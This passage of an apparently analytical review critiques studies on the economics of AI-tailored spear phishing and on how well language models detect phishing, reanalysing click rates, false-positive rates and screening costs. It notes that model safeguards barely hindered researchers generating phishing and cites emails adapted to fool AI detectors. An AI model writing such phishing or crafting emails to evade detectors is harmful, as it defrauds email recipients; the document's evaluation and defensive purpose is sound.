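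The $136 payoff is also uncertain. Heiding and colleagues attribute it to industry estimates, but it matches a figure that the technology site Comparitech took from FBI data for 2021, when 323,972 phishing reports came with total losses of $44.2 million, or $136 per report. If some people reported phishing without losing anything, this average already includes failed attacks, and multiplying it by a conversion rate counts those failures twice. The average also changes a lot from year to year. It was $225 in 2020, which would double the automated profit to about $133 an hour.

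These two corrections would make phishing more profitable, but realistic click rates would make it less so. In Czybik and colleagues' field experiment, AI-tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0%. Using that rate in the 2026 model, with everything else unchanged, turns the automated profit of $65.7 an hour at the US wage into a loss of about $18. The human-tailored emails, with a 24.2% click rate and seven minutes spent on each, would lose about $28 an hour. At the global wage both would be profitable, at about $14 an hour for the AI and $4 for the person. AI is therefore about three times as profitable per hour at that wage when compared with emails a person actually tailored. An attacker with better models and unwarned targets could earn more.

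Heiding and colleagues leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they say this probably makes their profit estimates too high. They build on the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which criminals weigh their gains against the risk of punishment, but their formula has no term for getting caught. They note that profits could fall once people and companies adapt.

The model also doesn't cover attackers who want something other than money, such as the hackers who phished John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The authors mention this attack as an exception to their conclusion that full automation is always the best choice. Half an hour of an expert's time costs very little compared with the value of such a target, so even a small improvement in the chance of success would be worth paying for.

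## How well language models detect phishing

In both studies, Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models can recognize phishing. A useful detector has a high detection rate, which is the share of phishing emails it flags, and a low false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate emails it flags by mistake.

### Four chatbots and 20 emails

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues gave 20 emails to four chatbots: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and ChatLLaMA, which used a model from Meta. Four emails came from each of the experiment's four groups, and the other four were legitimate emails from the researchers' own inboxes. The researchers asked each chatbot the purpose of each email. They also asked how likely the email was to be suspicious, which they call priming for suspicion.

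Claude did best. When asked about the emails' purpose, it recognized 75% of the control emails as malicious but only 25% of GPT-4's emails and 25% of the combined ones. When primed, it flagged 75% of the control emails and every email from GPT-4, the V-Triad and the combined method. Each group had four emails, so 25% is one email. The researchers say they would need a larger sample to draw firm conclusions.

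Bard and ChatLLaMA sometimes gave very different answers to the same question. When the researchers repeatedly asked Bard whether an email could be suspicious, its estimate often rose by 10 to 20 points each time and eventually reached 100% even for harmless emails.

Heiding and colleagues report that the models sometimes detected phishing better than people did. But their figure for humans is the share of volunteers who didn't click, so anyone who never opened the email, or didn't want a Starbucks card, counts as having detected it. The researchers used the same measure in 2024. A fair comparison would require people to judge the same emails the models judged.

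### The larger test in 2024

In the second study, Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. The models saw the sender's address, the subject and the text, and rated how suspicious each email was from 0 to 100. The researchers counted an email as flagged if it scored 50 or more.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
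|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent to volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented targets | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

(The 18% combines five groups that the paper lists separately.)

Claude flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%), while GPT-4o flagged about a quarter of them. A lower cut-off would not have helped GPT-4o much, because its average score was 24 for the phishing emails that Claude had written for invented targets and 22 for legitimate mail. Claude gave those two groups average scores of 79 and 15.

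Claude did worst on everyday phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easy. Some of these emails came from a 2007 collection that may have been in the models' training data. The researchers reasonably argue that if Claude had relied on memorization, it should have done better on these emails than on new ones. The collection also contains ordinary spam, so some of the ten emails that Claude missed may have been spam rather than phishing.

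Claude's perfect score on the 301 AI-written emails is less impressive than it looks because all of them came from the same set of writing instructions. They make up 83% of the phishing emails in the test. When the researchers asked Claude to explain its suspicions, it often cited the sender's address or other sender details, so it may have been recognizing one style of email or one kind of doubtful sender. The test doesn't show how well Claude would recognize AI-written phishing from a different source.

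### No errors in 18 emails

The paper's abstract reports "zero false positives", but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 15%, a detector would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. The authors acknowledge that having so few legitimate emails limits what they can say about general email filtering.

The false-positive rate matters because most email is legitimate. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing. At its detection rate, Claude would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing emails. If its false-positive rate were 5%, it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 legitimate emails, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to be just under 1% for half the flags to be correct. To show that it was below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test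 about 300 legitimate emails without a single false positive.

### Does priming cause false alarms?

Heiding and colleagues recommend priming because they found that it improved detection without increasing false positives. They based this on a smaller test in the same study, in which they gave five models 15 phishing emails and five legitimate ones. Claude, when primed, classified all 20 correctly. But they also report that some models, like Mistral, had "extensive false positives" when primed, so the finding doesn't hold for models in general. The larger test doesn't show the effect of priming, because the researchers asked for a suspicion score on every email and had no unprimed results to compare.

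In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how instructions affect phishing detection in 11 models, using 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. With a minimal instruction, the models on average missed 43% of the phishing emails and blocked 23% of the legitimate ones. When instructed to put security first, they missed 7% of the phishing emails but blocked 57% of the legitimate ones.

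Newer Claude models had some of the highest false alarm rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of the phishing but also blocked 70.2% of the legitimate mail, averaged over six instructions. The exact rates may not apply to real inboxes, because a language model wrote all the emails and Litvak chose phishing links that were hard to recognize. The comparison between instructions is more reliable, because each instruction was tested on the same emails.

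More specific instructions worked better. When Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's address matched the links, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. But almost all the legitimate emails in the set had links that matched the sender's address. On 100 other legitimate emails that linked to a site other than the sender's, such as a shared document, the same model blocked 72%.

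### Newer models and more legitimate mail

Later tests support the high detection rate better than they support the absence of false alarms. None of them ran a leading current model on a large set of real mail in which only about 1% was phishing, so the evidence comes from several imperfect tests.

The most encouraging result is for a newer Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) asked it to sort 23,100 emails, most of them AI-written variants of real ones, into phishing, spam and valid mail. The model passed only 33 phishing emails as valid, but labeled 398 valid emails as phishing. When it also saw the sender, links and attachment names, these errors fell to 13 and 215. If about a third of the emails were valid, the false-positive rate was roughly 5% without the extra details and 3% with them. At 3%, the company with 10,000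 emails would still get about 300 false alarms.

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on a more realistic mix of 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails, with three different instructions. Depending on the model and instruction, between 34% and 84% of phishing flags were correct. Claude reached 84%, catching 16 of the 20 phishing emails with about three false alarms. If only 1% of emails were phishing, two out of three flags would be wrong at Claude's error rates.

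On a separate set of 170 legitimate emails, Claude's false-positive rate was 2.4% in English but averaged 24.1% after the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting phishing web addresses fell from 0.785 to 0.559 when the share of phishing addresses in the test data fell from 10% to 1%. The F1 score combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flags that are correct.

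Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, tested newer models on 1,500 emails, half of them phishing. The systems caught at least 92% of the phishing emails, but only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. This is weak evidence of how well models can detect phishing by reading emails, because they saw only the sender, the subject and a few summary figures, such as the number of spelling errors.

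A language model may not be the best tool for the first check. *CT0* (2026) reports that a model built for security work caught 92.6% of phishing in a test of 1,000 emails, with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. A simple check of web domains and hosting caught 83.8%, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In the example with 10,000 emails, the security model would catch about 93 phishing emails and raise 673 false alarms, while the simple check would catch 84 and raise about 20 false alarms.

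### Whether screening pays

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They then calculate what share of emails must be phishing for the prevented losses to cover this cost.

Break-even share = cost per email ÷ (detection rate × loss per successful fraud × click rate × conversion rate)

The researchers value each fraud at $136, as in their estimate of attackers' profits. At the lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, they estimate that screening would break even if phishing made up 0.69% of email for GPT-5, 1.12% for Claude Opus and 2.56% for Gemini 3 Pro. They cite an estimate that phishing makes up roughly 1% of all email, and conclude that screening may already pay for itself in some circumstances.

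The printed formula gives these thresholds only if the click rate is left out, which amounts to assuming that everyone who receives a phishing email clicks. For example, the threshold for Claude Opus is $0.00894 ÷ (97.6% × $136 × 0.6%), or 1.12%. With the 54% click rate from the experiment, the thresholds nearly double, to between 1.3% and 4.8%, and none of the three models saves more than it costs at a 1% phishing share. At the middle conversion rate of 2.35%, they fall to about 0.3% for GPT-5, 0.5% for Claude Opus and 1.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

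The prices are also for newer models than the ones whose detection rates the researchers measured. The thresholds imply detection rates of about 60% for GPT-5 and 20% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini figure is probably much too low, since Gemini 3.1 Pro missed very little phishing in Toth and colleagues' test. A higher detection rate would make screening more worthwhile.

A larger omission is the cost of false alarms. If each one takes a minute to check at the US wage of $34.55 an hour, the 495 false alarms among 10,000 emails would cost about $285. Screening those emails with Claude Opus would cost another $89 and prevent losses of about $167 at the middle conversion rate, so the company would lose money overall. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would gain about $20.

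### Attackers and defenders

Heiding and colleagues expect attackers to benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Attackers can profit immediately and refine their emails quickly, and the models' safeguards did little to stop the researchers. Organizations, however, have to set up a detector, change their policies and win their users' trust.

Later work gives some support to the argument about refining emails. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found that six recent models caught every phishing email from older public collections. But in a test of nine other models, four caught fewer than 10% of the emails that the researchers had adapted to fool AI systems.

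The argument about slow adoption is weaker, because an organization may not need to build its own detector. Litvak notes that Gmail and Outlook already offer AI features that flag suspicious messages. Heiding and colleagues urge organizations not to wait, calling the technology "ready and effective", but their test had too few legitimate emails to support that advice.

They also propose protecting people with the same kind of profile that an attacker would use against them. A spam filter could adapt to its user's weaknesses, and a training program could teach people about the attacks most likely to fool them. The profile could also show people which public information about them is useful to attackers but not to them, so that they could remove it.

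Some evidence supports personalized filtering. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, tested models on 250 phishing emails and 250 legitimate ones from real mailboxes. The false-positive rate of Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell from 12% to 4% when the researchers also gave it similar emails from the user's past mail and reputation data on links and domains. They added both at once, so the past mail may not account for the whole improvement. The personal data was also a record of the user's normal correspondence, not a profile of psychological weaknesses.

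In their 2023 paper, Heiding and colleagues suggested that a language model could personalize training by choosing what to teach each person and how, and keep the lessons to a few minutes of reading. They have not tested such training. Litvak cites a trial of ordinary training by Rozema and Davis with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive exercises significantly reduced clicks on phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues list a lack of personalization among the reasons training fails, but it is still unknown whether personalizing it would reduce clicks.
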